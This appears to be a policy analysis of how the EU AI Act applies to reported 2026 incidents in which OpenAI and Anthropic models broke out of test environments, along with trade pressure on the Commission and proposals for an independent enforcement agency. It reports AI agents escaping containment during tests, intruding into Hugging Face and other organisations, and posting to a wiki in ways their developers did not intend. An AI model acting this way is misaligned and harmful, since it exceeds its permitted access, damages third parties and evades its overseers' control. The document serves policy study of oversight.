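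The timing of the incidents makes it harder for the Commission to impose fines. The known break-ins all happened before 2 August 2026, when the Act's article on fines began to apply. The companies' safety duties had already applied for a year, but EU law does not normally let an authority impose a penalty that was not in force at the time of the conduct. If OpenAI's test environment was inadequate in July and the company fixed it before August, a fine for that failure would be vulnerable to challenge in court.

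The dates are less of an obstacle if a breach continued into August. For example, a company might still have failed to report an incident, or might still have been using a risk assessment that took no account of models escaping during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Treating them that way would help the Commission with the dates, because a company keeps using its risk assessment long after a single test ends. It would not by itself answer the objection that the Act exempts research.

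### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Such activities must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

#### The case for the exclusion

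Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, the situation described in Article 2(8). He adds that the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models that are on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports him because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

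The exception for real-world testing does not fit the Hugging Face incident well, even though the company's servers were part of the real world. Article 3 of the Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A hospital that tries out diagnostic software on real patients for three months fits this definition. The agent, however, broke out of a laboratory by accident, and nobody had planned a test on Hugging Face.

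There is also a practical argument for the exclusion. Developers have to test dangerous abilities before release, and a company that risks a fine whenever such a test goes wrong might run fewer tests or choose easier ones.

#### The case for applying the Act

Uuk told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world. Article 2(8) gives this reading some support because it exempts an activity, not a model. The test may be exempt while it stays inside the company, but an intrusion into someone else's servers is hard to describe as the developer's research.

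Other parts of the Act apply before release. The duty to notify the Commission of a model's training compute can arise before training starts. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release or use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and the Code of Practice calls for signatories to manage risk throughout that lifecycle. If Article 2(8) exempted everything before release, the word "development" in Article 55 would have little effect.

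A company could answer that the word still covers development after release, such as further training of a model already on sale. It could also read Article 55 as binding a provider from the day of release, by which time the provider must have assessed the risks from the model's development. On that reading, a provider has no duty under Article 55 for a model it never releases. Signing the Code would not change this, because the Code shows how to fulfil duties under the Act and cannot create new ones. OpenAI could therefore break a promise in the Code without breaking the law.

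The Commission's third argument, which it made to MLex, is that a company's internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. It said it would assess each incident case by case. The Act's preamble gives this argument some support. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if the use does not affect people's rights. If a break-in exposed users' personal data, the use might not meet the second condition.

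This argument is stronger when a company's unreleased model writes the code for its commercial products every day, because the model is then plausibly essential to those products. It is harder to apply to a security test. Every test before release helps a company to offer a product, so if that were enough to place a model on the market, Article 2(8) would exempt almost no testing.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, said a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exclusion. If the exclusion covers models that escape, he thinks legislators would have to update the Act, because the risk begins when the technology exists rather than when a company starts selling it.

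If a company never releases a research model, the exclusion probably covers the test itself. It is much less certain that the exclusion also covers what the model does after escaping, and no court has ruled on this. The requests for information have a stronger legal basis than a fine would, because both companies sell advanced models in the EU. To judge whether they manage the risks of those models, the office needs to know how they contain and test models.

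#### If the model was already on sale

The exclusion ends when a company places a model on the market, so the Commission's best option may be to show that a model in one of the tests was already on the market. Its guidelines help with this because they treat all versions from the same large pre-training run as one model.

| Model in the test | On the EU market under the guidelines? | Strength of the research exclusion |
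|---|---|---|
| A research model with its own pre-training run, which the company never released | No | Strong for the test itself |
| An unreleased version from the same pre-training run as a model on sale | Yes | Weak, if the courts accept the guidelines |
| A model on sale, which the company tests with its safeguards off | Yes | Very weak |

At least two OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that the one chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. That model belongs in the first row of the table if it had its own pre-training run, and in the second if OpenAI developed it from the same run as a product. The office can ask OpenAI which is the case.

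The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol is a released product, available in Europe, so its provider has to secure it and report serious incidents. This is the strongest argument for applying the Act, but it depends on whether Sol was already on sale in Europe during the attack, which took place over a weekend before 16 July. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, so Sol may still have been unreleased at the time. Even if it was on sale, the Commission would have to work out what Sol contributed to an attack that the research model mostly carried out.

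Anthropic's tests raise the same question. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* lists Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model. The exclusion would give Anthropic less protection for the first two, which have product names, if they were on the EU market when the incidents happened.

A company could also have more time to comply if its model is linked to an older one. If the pre-training run goes back to a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025, the provider has until August 2027.

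### When a company must report an incident

If the duties apply, the provider must report serious incidents "without undue delay". In ordinary usage, the phrase allows time to establish that something serious happened and that the model was involved, but not to wait for a complete investigation or delay the report for public relations reasons. EU data protection law uses the same phrase for personal data breaches and adds a limit of 72 hours where feasible, but the AI Act sets no such limit.

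For signatories of the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the reporting deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of an incident, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains. The Code allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. If a company discovers in July an incident that happened in April, its report is therefore not automatically late.

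The break-in at Hugging Face fits the five-day category best. If OpenAI realised that its models were involved only when Hugging Face published its announcement on 16 July, the deadline was 21 July, the day OpenAI went public. It had briefed the Commission before that, so it would have met the deadline if the briefing counted as a report. If its staff noticed during the attack, the five days ran out by 17 July. The office can request OpenAI's internal messages, which should show when the company found out.

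The wiki is harder to classify. OpenAI treated it as misalignment, meaning that the agents behaved in a way the company had not intended, rather than as a security incident. Nobody has shown that the posts caused measurable harm. The Next Web therefore thinks the episode fits none of the Code's categories cleanly, and it may not have been a "serious incident" under the Act. OpenAI said in September that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised a framework within weeks. OpenAI had signed a code with reporting deadlines, so its claim is too broad in general, but it is fairly accurate for this case.

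If the Commission did consider the wiki a serious incident, OpenAI may have missed the deadline for reporting it. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks before the public confirmation on 5 September. If they learned on 15 August, for example, the five-day deadline would have ended on 20 August and the 15-day one on 30 August. OpenAI might have filed its report by then, but the Commission will not say when it received the report.

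The Commission may find it easier to prove an effect on the EU for the wiki incident than for the attack on Hugging Face, because the website was in Austria. But the wiki incident caused less damage, so the Commission may find it harder to prove that it was serious.

Küsters wants the Commission to use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to settle how companies must report incidents that occur in tests before release. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. The comparison is useful because experimental aircraft can also harm people on the ground. The Commission could add a reporting rule to the Code at the first review, due by July 2027. But if Article 2(8) exempts these tests, a company that ignored the rule would not break the law, and only the legislators could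 make it compulsory.

### How the office found out

None of the known incidents first came to light through the office's own monitoring, as far as the public record shows.

| Incident | Who discovered it | How the Commission learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI later identified its own models | OpenAI told it before going public |
| Three organisations that Anthropic's models entered | Anthropic, when it reviewed old tests | Anthropic told it before going public |
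| Austrian wiki | Outside researchers | OpenAI filed a report, on an undisclosed date |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers published the details | Not public |

Blaming the office alone would be unfair, because it cannot observe a company's test environment and had no power to demand answers before August. OpenAI's own monitoring also missed the wiki. But several weeks or months passed between most of these events and the first public account, and a duty to report cannot shorten that delay if the company itself has not noticed the event.

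Victims could be a second source. A separate EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires many European companies to warn their national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours of a significant attack. But Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it, and European victims would often not know either, so their reports might never reach the AI Office. ENISA is well placed to pass on suspicious cases because it works with the national authorities and has been helping the Commission with these incidents.

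The companies' accounts are also hard to verify. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance notes that a second account of the July attack exists only because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. The public count of six runs in the Anthropic incidents comes from the company's own review, and the AI Office has to decide whether to trust that review or examine the logs.

The second set of requests partly solves this problem. The office asked for *all* instances in which models breached containment, so a company that leaves one out has given an incomplete answer, and the Commission can fine it for that. A company could still refuse to answer about unreleased models, arguing that Article 2(8) puts them beyond the office's reach. But it would then have to defend the exclusion openly, and any fine for refusing would concern conduct after 2 August, when the Commission could already impose fines.

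## Political and commercial pressure on the Commission as enforcer

The Commission may open its first cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American, and the commissioners who would vote on a fine are also responsible for the EU's trade relations with the United States. The Commission has announced no fines under the AI Act's rules on models, so the best evidence of how it behaves under pressure comes from its enforcement of two older laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA limits how "gatekeepers" such as Apple and Google treat the businesses that reach customers through them.

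### Threats from Washington

In February 2025, a month after returning to office, President Trump ordered the US Trade Representative to scrutinise both laws, according to the law firm Steptoe. Steptoe estimates that complying with them costs American technology companies up to $50 billion a year, but this assumes that they spend 2 percent of their worldwide revenue on compliance.

The laws soon became part of the trade talks. In August 2025 the EU and the US promised in a published text to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" (Quartz, *Trump is jeopardizing his trade deal with the European Union*). Days later Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs and limits on chip exports. The Commission replied that Europe had a "sovereign right" to regulate American companies on its territory (Courthouse News, *EU defies Trump's digital tax ultimatum, rattling a fragile trade deal*, 2025).

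That autumn, US officials openly demanded concessions on digital rules in return for lower tariffs on European steel. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, called this blackmail, according to *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. In December, the US Trade Representative threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists Mistral AI, the EU's best-known model developer, among the companies the Trade Representative named.

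The US government also threatened individuals. In August 2025 Trump spoke of sanctions on EU officials who enforced the DSA (Bruegel, *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority*, 2025). On 23 December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. Four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The fifth was Thierry Breton, who had championed the DSA as a commissioner and signed the decision that created the AI Office.

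The bans concerned online speech rather than AI safety, and none of them targeted a serving official. Even so, a civil servant who signs a decision against an American company can now imagine personal consequences, and any resulting caution would not appear in the public record. The Commission still opened a new case a month later, a DSA investigation into Grok, the AI chatbot built into X.

Washington has complained much less about the AI Act than about the DSA, the DMA and digital taxes. The clearest exception came in April 2025, when Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several governments to oppose the draft Code of Practice. The Greek newspaper Proto Thema also reports that the US used the trade talks in 2026 to seek looser rules on several subjects, including AI.

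The Commission calls its digital laws non-negotiable, but it does discuss them with the US. In April 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer confirmed talks with the Commission about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), "really for the first time ever", a remark quoted in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) from ITIF, a Washington think tank. The Commission still fined Google under the DMA three months later.

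Still, the Commission has given way to trade threats before. Bruegel cites its 2012 reversal on charging flights to and from other continents for their emissions. In 2021 the Commission suspended work on a digital levy, and in 2024 it dropped sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services. All three were public changes to a rule or a proposal. None involved dropping a case against a company, which would be much easier to hide.

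### What the fines under other digital laws show

The main decisions against large American companies since Trump's return are these:

| Company and law | Case opened | Preliminary findings | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, DMA | 25 March 2024 | 24 June 2024 | 23 April 2025 | €500 million |
| Meta, DMA | 25 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 | 23 April 2025 | €200 million |
| Google (advertising technology), competition law | 22 June 2021 | 14 June 2023 | 5 September 2025 | €2.95 billion |
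| X, DSA | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | 5 December 2025 | €120 million |
| Google (Search and Play), DMA | 25 March 2024 | 19 March 2025 | 23 July 2026 | €890 million |

There have been other penalties. Steptoe counts two platforms with DSA penalties, and *La UE impulsa una avalancha de multas contra las grandes tecnológicas* (Fageda, 2026) describes several sanctions within a few days in July 2026.

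#### Timing

The Commission mostly did not keep its decisions away from delicate moments in the trade talks, as it presumably would have done if it wanted to avoid a confrontation. It fined Apple and Meta during a 90-day pause in Trump's tariffs, when the two sides were supposed to be negotiating. EU officials denied any political calculation and the companies disagreed, according to Axios' *Trump's trade war collides with EU's moves on Big Tech* (2025). The Commission fined X less than two weeks after the American demand over steel.

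In July 2026 the Commission had even more warning of possible US retaliation. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that 25 members of Congress urged Trump on 21 July to open trade investigations into the EU's technology rules. Two days later the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers direct customers to cheaper offers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Virkkunen, who would also propose any fine under the AI Act, publicly told Google to end the breaches.

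Trump reacted within a day by announcing an investigation into the "robbing" of American companies, predicting a substantial tariff and saying the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The Commission still sent its first information requests under the AI Act a month later. The requests also went to European and Asian companies, which makes it harder to accuse the AI Office of singling out American ones.

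Some evidence suggests that the Commission has delayed decisions for political reasons. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission had held back its decision on X while it tried to finish the trade talks. In early September, Reuters reported that it had postponed the advertising fine on Google after Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, objected. The Reuters report matters for the AI Office because it describes a commissioner with another portfolio holding up a finished case, which the College makes possible. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the Commission eventually issued both fines, Google's four days after the planned date and X's almost five months after the Financial Times report.

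The Commission took 28 months to decide its DMA case against Google, compared with 13 for the cases against Apple and Meta, which it opened on the same day. The DMA asks the Commission to aim for 12. The Google case was already behind when Trump returned to office in January 2025, so US pressure probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Apple and Meta had received their preliminary findings the previous summer, and Google had received none. The complexity of the search case probably explains that early delay, but it may not explain all of the 16 months between Google's preliminary findings and its fine, since Apple and Meta waited only about ten.

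#### Size

The fines under the DMA have been small for companies of this size. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of $403 billion in 2025, and the two fines together were worth about $1 billion:

1 ÷ 403 ≈ 0.25 percent

The fines on Apple and Meta could have reached 10 percent of each company's revenue, but each came to roughly 0.15 percent. In 2018, by contrast, the Commission fined Google more than 4 percent of Alphabet's revenue for abusing the dominance of its Android operating system.

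The length of the infringements explains part of the difference. Google's conduct over Android had lasted more than seven years, while its DMA duties had applied for less than two and a half. But the durations differ by a factor of about three, and the fines, as a share of revenue, by a factor of more than 15. The law behind each case probably matters too. Competition fines start from the sales that the infringement affected, and the Commission has set them for decades, whereas the DMA is new and has no such formula. The September 2025 fine supports this explanation, because the Commission imposed it under competition law during the trade dispute and it came to about 1 percent of Alphabet's revenue.

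A political explanation is therefore more plausible for the size of the fines than for their timing, but the size doesn't prove one. In addition to fining Google, the Commission gave it 60 days to comply or face periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of turnover, as PPC Land (2026) reported. The Commission has no clear power to impose such penalties on model providers, so a small fine under the AI Act would be backed by a weaker threat of further penalties. A fine of 0.25 percent of turnover would be €25 million for a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, a twelfth of the maximum.

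The courts can't quickly settle whether a Commission decision was right. On 2 July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union announced in a press release, *Google Android*, that it had upheld a fine of around €4.1 billion, eight years after the Commission's decision. Commissioners who face a tariff threat will usually have left office before the courts rule.

In March 2026, Bruegel found no evidence that the Commission had enforced the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act incorrectly. It warned that this finding meant little so far, because there had been few decisions and a case that the Commission never opens leaves almost no trace.

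### Lobbying over the Code and calls for a pause

Companies had their best chance to influence the rules on models while independent experts were drafting the Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment, but model providers also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the work. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, criticised this as privileged access. The workshops had a practical purpose, since only the providers knew how they tested their models, but the workshops still gave these companies more opportunity to shape the text than anyone else had.

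The drafts moved somewhat closer to what the companies wanted. The third draft, from March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to an optional list. MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act protested to Virkkunen. The final Code still leaves discrimination out of the four named risks that every signatory must assess, although signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But the Code kept outside evaluation of models, with exceptions, despite objections from industry groups. Nobody has published evidence that a particular company's request produced a particular change.

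The American letter against the Code is a similar case. The Code was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July. The letter may have contributed to the delay, but the Commission said that participants had asked for more time, and the drafters still had many disagreements to resolve.

Research on other regulators suggests that lobbying may reduce enforcement. Bruegel cites Lambert (2019), who found that US regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. However, US bank supervision differs greatly from the AI Office's work, and well-run banks, which would face less enforcement anyway, may lobby more.

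In June 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the AI Act's rules confusing and wanted to delay them. On 3 July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Commission spokesman Regnier replied the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period.

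The Commission kept to its answer for general-purpose AI models. Their providers' duties began on 2 August 2025 as planned, and Mistral signed the Code. For high-risk systems, the Commission kept to its answer for less than five months.

### How the AI Omnibus came about

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a programme to simplify EU law. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness inspired much of that programme, had called in September for a pause in the high-risk rules. The day before the proposal, France and Germany backed a one-year delay.

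The European standards bodies were also late with the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show that their high-risk systems complied, and many member states had not designated their authorities. The Commission therefore proposed to link the new start date to the readiness of standards and other support, and to set December 2027 as the latest date for most systems, as Christoph describes. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. They had to finish before 2 August 2026, when the original rules would have started to apply, and did so in July.

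American pressure may have contributed to the delay. In November 2025 the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official who said the Commission had been discussing adjustments to the AI Act with the Trump administration. That is evidence of contact, and American companies wanted the delay. But European governments and manufacturers wanted it too, and the missing standards would have been a problem under any American president.

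The content of the Omnibus also suggests that the Commission was not giving in to Washington. The companies with the most advanced models are mostly American, so a Commission trying to please Trump would have had good reason to delay enforcement of the model rules. The Omnibus kept the August 2026 date for those rules and delayed duties that fall heavily on European banks, hospitals and machine makers. It also gave the AI Office new powers over products such as ChatGPT. The simplest explanation for the delay is that the high-risk rules were not ready, whereas model providers already had a Code to follow.

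However, keeping the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers was politically easy. The Commission decides when to open a case, so a government that wanted leniency for its companies would care more about how the Commission used its powers than about when they began. The plan to hire more enforcement staff in 2027 is better evidence that the Commission means to use those powers.

#### Resistance from the member states

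Italy and Germany were among the countries that opposed giving the AI Office a larger role in supervising AI systems, according to MLex's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*. They argued that this would undermine national regulators.

This pressure very probably changed the law. The Commission's proposal excluded AI in products with their own EU safety legislation from the office's new role. The final text adds several more exceptions, including for policing and border control, where national governments are protective of their powers. But the dispute was about AI systems. The Commission already had exclusive powers over models, and the Omnibus did not change them.

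In November 2023, during the negotiations on the original Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the largest models. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha lobbied for much the same thing. The three governments failed to prevent binding rules, but the Act lets providers use a code to show that they comply.

### The Commission's own interest in AI investment

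Some of the pressure comes from inside the Commission. In February 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. These centres need chips that come mainly from American companies. The EU said in the trade text of August 2025 that it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of them. Trump's threat to restrict chip exports therefore targeted one of the Commission's own priorities. EUISS (2025), an analysis from the EU's institute for security studies, argues that he has increasingly used such dependence as leverage in the trade war.

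The aim of attracting investment has already influenced legislation. In the same week as von der Leyen's announcement, the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for damage caused by AI. US Vice President JD Vance had just attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris, so the withdrawal looked like a concession. Virkkunen denied this and said the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive. The list of withdrawals must have taken more than a few days to prepare, which supports her account. Her account also means that the Commission was willing to give up a law on AI for the sake of competitiveness, even without an American threat.

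No comparable evidence exists for an enforcement decision. The same interest could also lead the Commission to enforce the rules excessively, if officials hoped that penalties on American firms would help European ones. Bruegel takes this risk as seriously as the risk of leniency, and notes that the AI Act's concept of systemic risk is vague enough to be used for political ends.

It is hard to judge whether the Commission's enforcement is protectionist. In July 2026, for example, the Commission ordered Google to give competing AI services equal access to features on Android devices (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). This could help the French company Mistral, but OpenAI and Anthropic have far more users and would probably benefit more, so the order is weak evidence of protectionism.

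### Pressure to enforce harder

French President Emmanuel Macron has accused the Commission of being reluctant to take on large American technology companies. France's position depends on whose companies are involved, since its government had resisted binding rules for models when they could have affected Mistral, a French company. In November 2025, the Socialist group in the European Parliament reportedly requested an inquiry into whether the Commission had failed to enforce the DSA.

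Public anger has changed the AI Act at least once. In the winter of 2025–26, Grok users generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Commission's Omnibus proposal contained no ban on AI systems that produce such images, but the Parliament and the Council then added one.

The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere had a more direct effect on the AI Office. Just before its powers began, researchers and civil society groups urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use them "with confidence and resolve", according to Soares. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had responded to the first incident with silence. The incidents clearly shaped the office's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The effect of the criticism is less clear, because any competent supervisor would have asked about the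 incidents anyway.

In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, published an open letter to the EU's heads of state and government in the European Council. They called for the Commission to use its full range of powers. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories say that systemic risk changed fundamentally during the year because the latest models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and some systems attacked European computer networks. They also ask EU leaders to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and argue that these measures would benefit European companies.

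The letter's demand for full enforcement is reasonable, provided that the Commission acts on the evidence in each case and not from a wish to use every power it has. Addressing the letter to national leaders is more awkward, because they have no formal say in whether the Commission fines OpenAI. If they can push the Commission to be strict, they can also push it to be lenient when a tariff threatens their car industry.

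Those leaders now seem less afraid of Trump. His party lost both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026) relays a Politico story in which diplomats, experts and lawmakers said that many EU countries had become less wary of a clash. One diplomat said that much of what Europe feared from Washington had already happened. However, Politico's story was mainly about a proposed digital tax, which Ireland and Malta still opposed. It also described an American investigation into "digital discrimination" as still to come, although Trump had announced one with immediate effect four months earlier.

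The first reports that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic came a month after the American elections. The Commission may have waited for the vote, but an ordinary investigation would have reached this stage at about the same time. It had sent its first requests for information in August, ten weeks before the vote and soon after Trump's tariff threat, and it needed time to read the replies and ask further questions.

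## Whether enforcement should move to an independent body

Several think tanks and political groups want an agency outside the Commission to enforce the EU's digital laws, so that commissioners who must also consider trade and industry no longer vote on fines. Supporters disagree about whether the agency should supervise AI models.

### The argument for independence

The argument has four steps:

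1. The Commission wants things that leniency could help it get, such as lower tariffs, member states' votes for its proposals and investment in computing centres.
2. Foreign governments and companies know this, so they have a reason to press for leniency.
3. Providers therefore doubt that the Commission will carry out its threats, and spend less on compliance.
4. An agency with no role in trade or industrial policy would gain nothing from leniency, so providers would take its threats more seriously.

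The first step describes the Commission's incentives accurately. Its behaviour is less clear, since it has fined American companies during trade talks but reportedly delayed some of those fines. On the third step, *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) argues that companies read such signals and treat compliance as negotiable. It notes that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025. But the EU also passed several large digital laws in that period, which would have attracted lobbying however strict the enforcer was.

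EU law already accepts much of this reasoning for other regulators. CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that the EU often requires national regulators to be independent of companies and politicians. The EU has no such rule for the Commission's own work as a regulator. In 2022 Didier Reynders, then justice commissioner, said that the Commission could not enforce data protection law the way it enforces the DMA and DSA, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority.

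#### Why a body that cannot give in might face less pressure

Bruegel supports the fourth step with a simple game. The EU gains *B* by enforcing its rules against an American company, and the US loses *L*. If the US responds with a tariff, the two sides also lose *D*<sub>EU</sub> and *D*<sub>US</sub>. Bruegel assumes that *D*<sub>EU</sub> > *B* > *L* > 0, so a trade war costs the EU more than enforcement is worth. With invented values of *B* = 3, *L* = 2, *D*<sub>EU</sub> = 5 and *D*<sub>US</sub> = 4, the results are:

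| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −2, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without threats, the EU does better by enforcing, whether or not the US imposes a tariff, and the US does better without a tariff. So the EU enforces and there is no trade war. But if the US can credibly threaten a tariff whenever the EU enforces, the EU gets −2 from enforcing and 0 from not enforcing, so it doesn't enforce.

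An independent agency removes the EU's option of giving in. The US payoff is then −6 if it imposes a tariff and −2 if it doesn't, so a tariff only adds to its losses. Bruegel calls this "burning the bridge", after the general who destroys his line of retreat so that the enemy knows he will fight.

The model doesn't predict that threats would stop if an independent body took over enforcement. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened the United Kingdom after Ofcom, the country's independent communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. The British government had no power to end the investigation, so Bruegel considers such threats empty in the long run.

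The weakness of this proposal is that a foreign government that could no longer get a case dropped could press the EU to amend the law instead. The AI Omnibus took less than nine months from proposal to application, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Still, the Parliament and the Council would have to vote for an amendment in public, whereas the Commission can drop a case before anyone knows it is preparing one.

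Research on existing regulators moderately supports the argument. Bruegel cites Koop and Hanretty (2018), who studied competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that formally independent ones ranked higher for the perceived quality of their work. Ma (2010) found that the benefit disappears if independence exists only on paper. In a broader survey, Koop and Jordana (2022) found that studies of utility and financial regulators showed either a benefit or no significant effect. None of this research covers AI, and a good reputation is only indirect evidence of good decisions.

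### What Bruegel and others have proposed

Bruegel's first proposal, from September 2025, was for a European Digital Authority to enforce the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act. The Commission would still decide which companies the strictest rules cover, because that involves political discretion. The authority would investigate breaches, impose penalties, enforce remedies and audit algorithms.

In March 2026 Bruegel narrowed this proposal to an agency for the DSA alone. It advised against moving enforcement of the DMA, which depends on close cooperation with the Commission's competition department. For the AI Act, it found that the disadvantages of a transfer currently outweigh the benefits. The rules on general-purpose models were added late, after the release of ChatGPT, and the Commission was already proposing amendments before the Act fully applied. Because the law was still changing, Bruegel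 wanted the people who understand AI to stay at the Commission, where they could help draft it.

That reasoning applies better to high-risk systems than to models, because the Omnibus left model providers' duties largely unchanged. But the ageing compute threshold and the dispute over unreleased models suggest the model rules will need changes too.

Zenner, who works for the MEP Axel Voss, and Koomen, an independent analyst, want an agency to cover AI models. They expect the rules to be settled enough for this by 2028, when the EU's next long-term budget begins. Their plan starts with a forum where existing regulators coordinate, followed by a Digital Enforcement Agency and eventually a change to the EU treaties.

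| | Bruegel, March 2026 | Zenner and Koomen, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | The largest platforms and search engines under the DSA | DSA, DMA and AI Act, plus some cross-border data cases |
| What the Commission keeps | Designating platforms; broad principles | Designating companies and systemic-risk models; policy |
| Who decides on fines | The agency | The agency's executive board |
| Appointment of the chair | Commission shortlist, Parliament's approval, appointment by the Council | The same, but excluding politicians and senior Commission officials |
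| Funding | Fees from supervised companies, on the model of existing agencies | Fees and protected lines in the EU budget |
| Staff | 200–250 | 450–500, about 140 of them for AI models and data |
| Legal route | Amend the DSA | A founding law under Article 114 of the EU's working treaty (TFEU), plus amendments to each digital law |

Both staffing estimates use the ratio at the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which expects to have just over 400 employees for 40 financial groups, or about ten per group. At that ratio, 14 AI companies would require about 140 people. The comparison is rough because only half of AMLA's staff will supervise those groups directly, and testing a frontier model is very different from checking a bank's records.

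Zenner and Koomen want to build their agency out of the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages EU spending programmes and already has offices, accountants and hiring procedures. An executive agency like HaDEA cannot enforce rules against companies, so the plan needs a founding law and amendments to several other laws. Reusing HaDEA's administration would therefore save little of the political effort. Their own blueprint contradicts their claim that the plan requires "no new EU agency, no standalone legislative proposal".

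### The case for leaving enforcement with the Commission

The EU treaties make the Commission responsible for overseeing the application of EU law, under the control of the Court of Justice. The Commission has enforced competition law against large companies since the 1960s, and the courts have spent decades defining its powers and the companies' rights. An independent agency could rely on some of that case law but would have to establish how it applied to a new institution. But the Commission's experienced competition lawyers work in another department, so the AI Office benefits from their experience only if it can borrow them.

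#### Accountability

The Commission answers to the European Parliament, which can question commissioners and dismiss them as a body by a two-thirds majority. The courts review its decisions, as they would review an agency's. CERRE argues that independence must come with accountability, because enforcement always involves policy choices. For example, an AI regulator with few staff must decide whether to test models first for hacking skills or for help with biological weapons. Elected politicians have a reasonable claim to influence that choice.

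They have a much weaker claim to influence whether OpenAI pays a fine. CERRE proposes shielding individual cases from such influence while keeping a legitimate channel for strategic priorities. An agency could do this, but under the present arrangement the same commissioner sets priorities and proposes fines.

#### Political weight

The Commission can also respond to a foreign government on equal terms. If Washington imposes tariffs over a fine, the Commission can propose tariffs in return, while the chair of an agency can only issue a statement. The chair would also have fewer diplomats to turn to if Washington extended its visa bans to regulators. However, defending a fine with trade measures ties enforcement more closely to trade, and supporters of independence want to separate the two.

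#### Time and expertise

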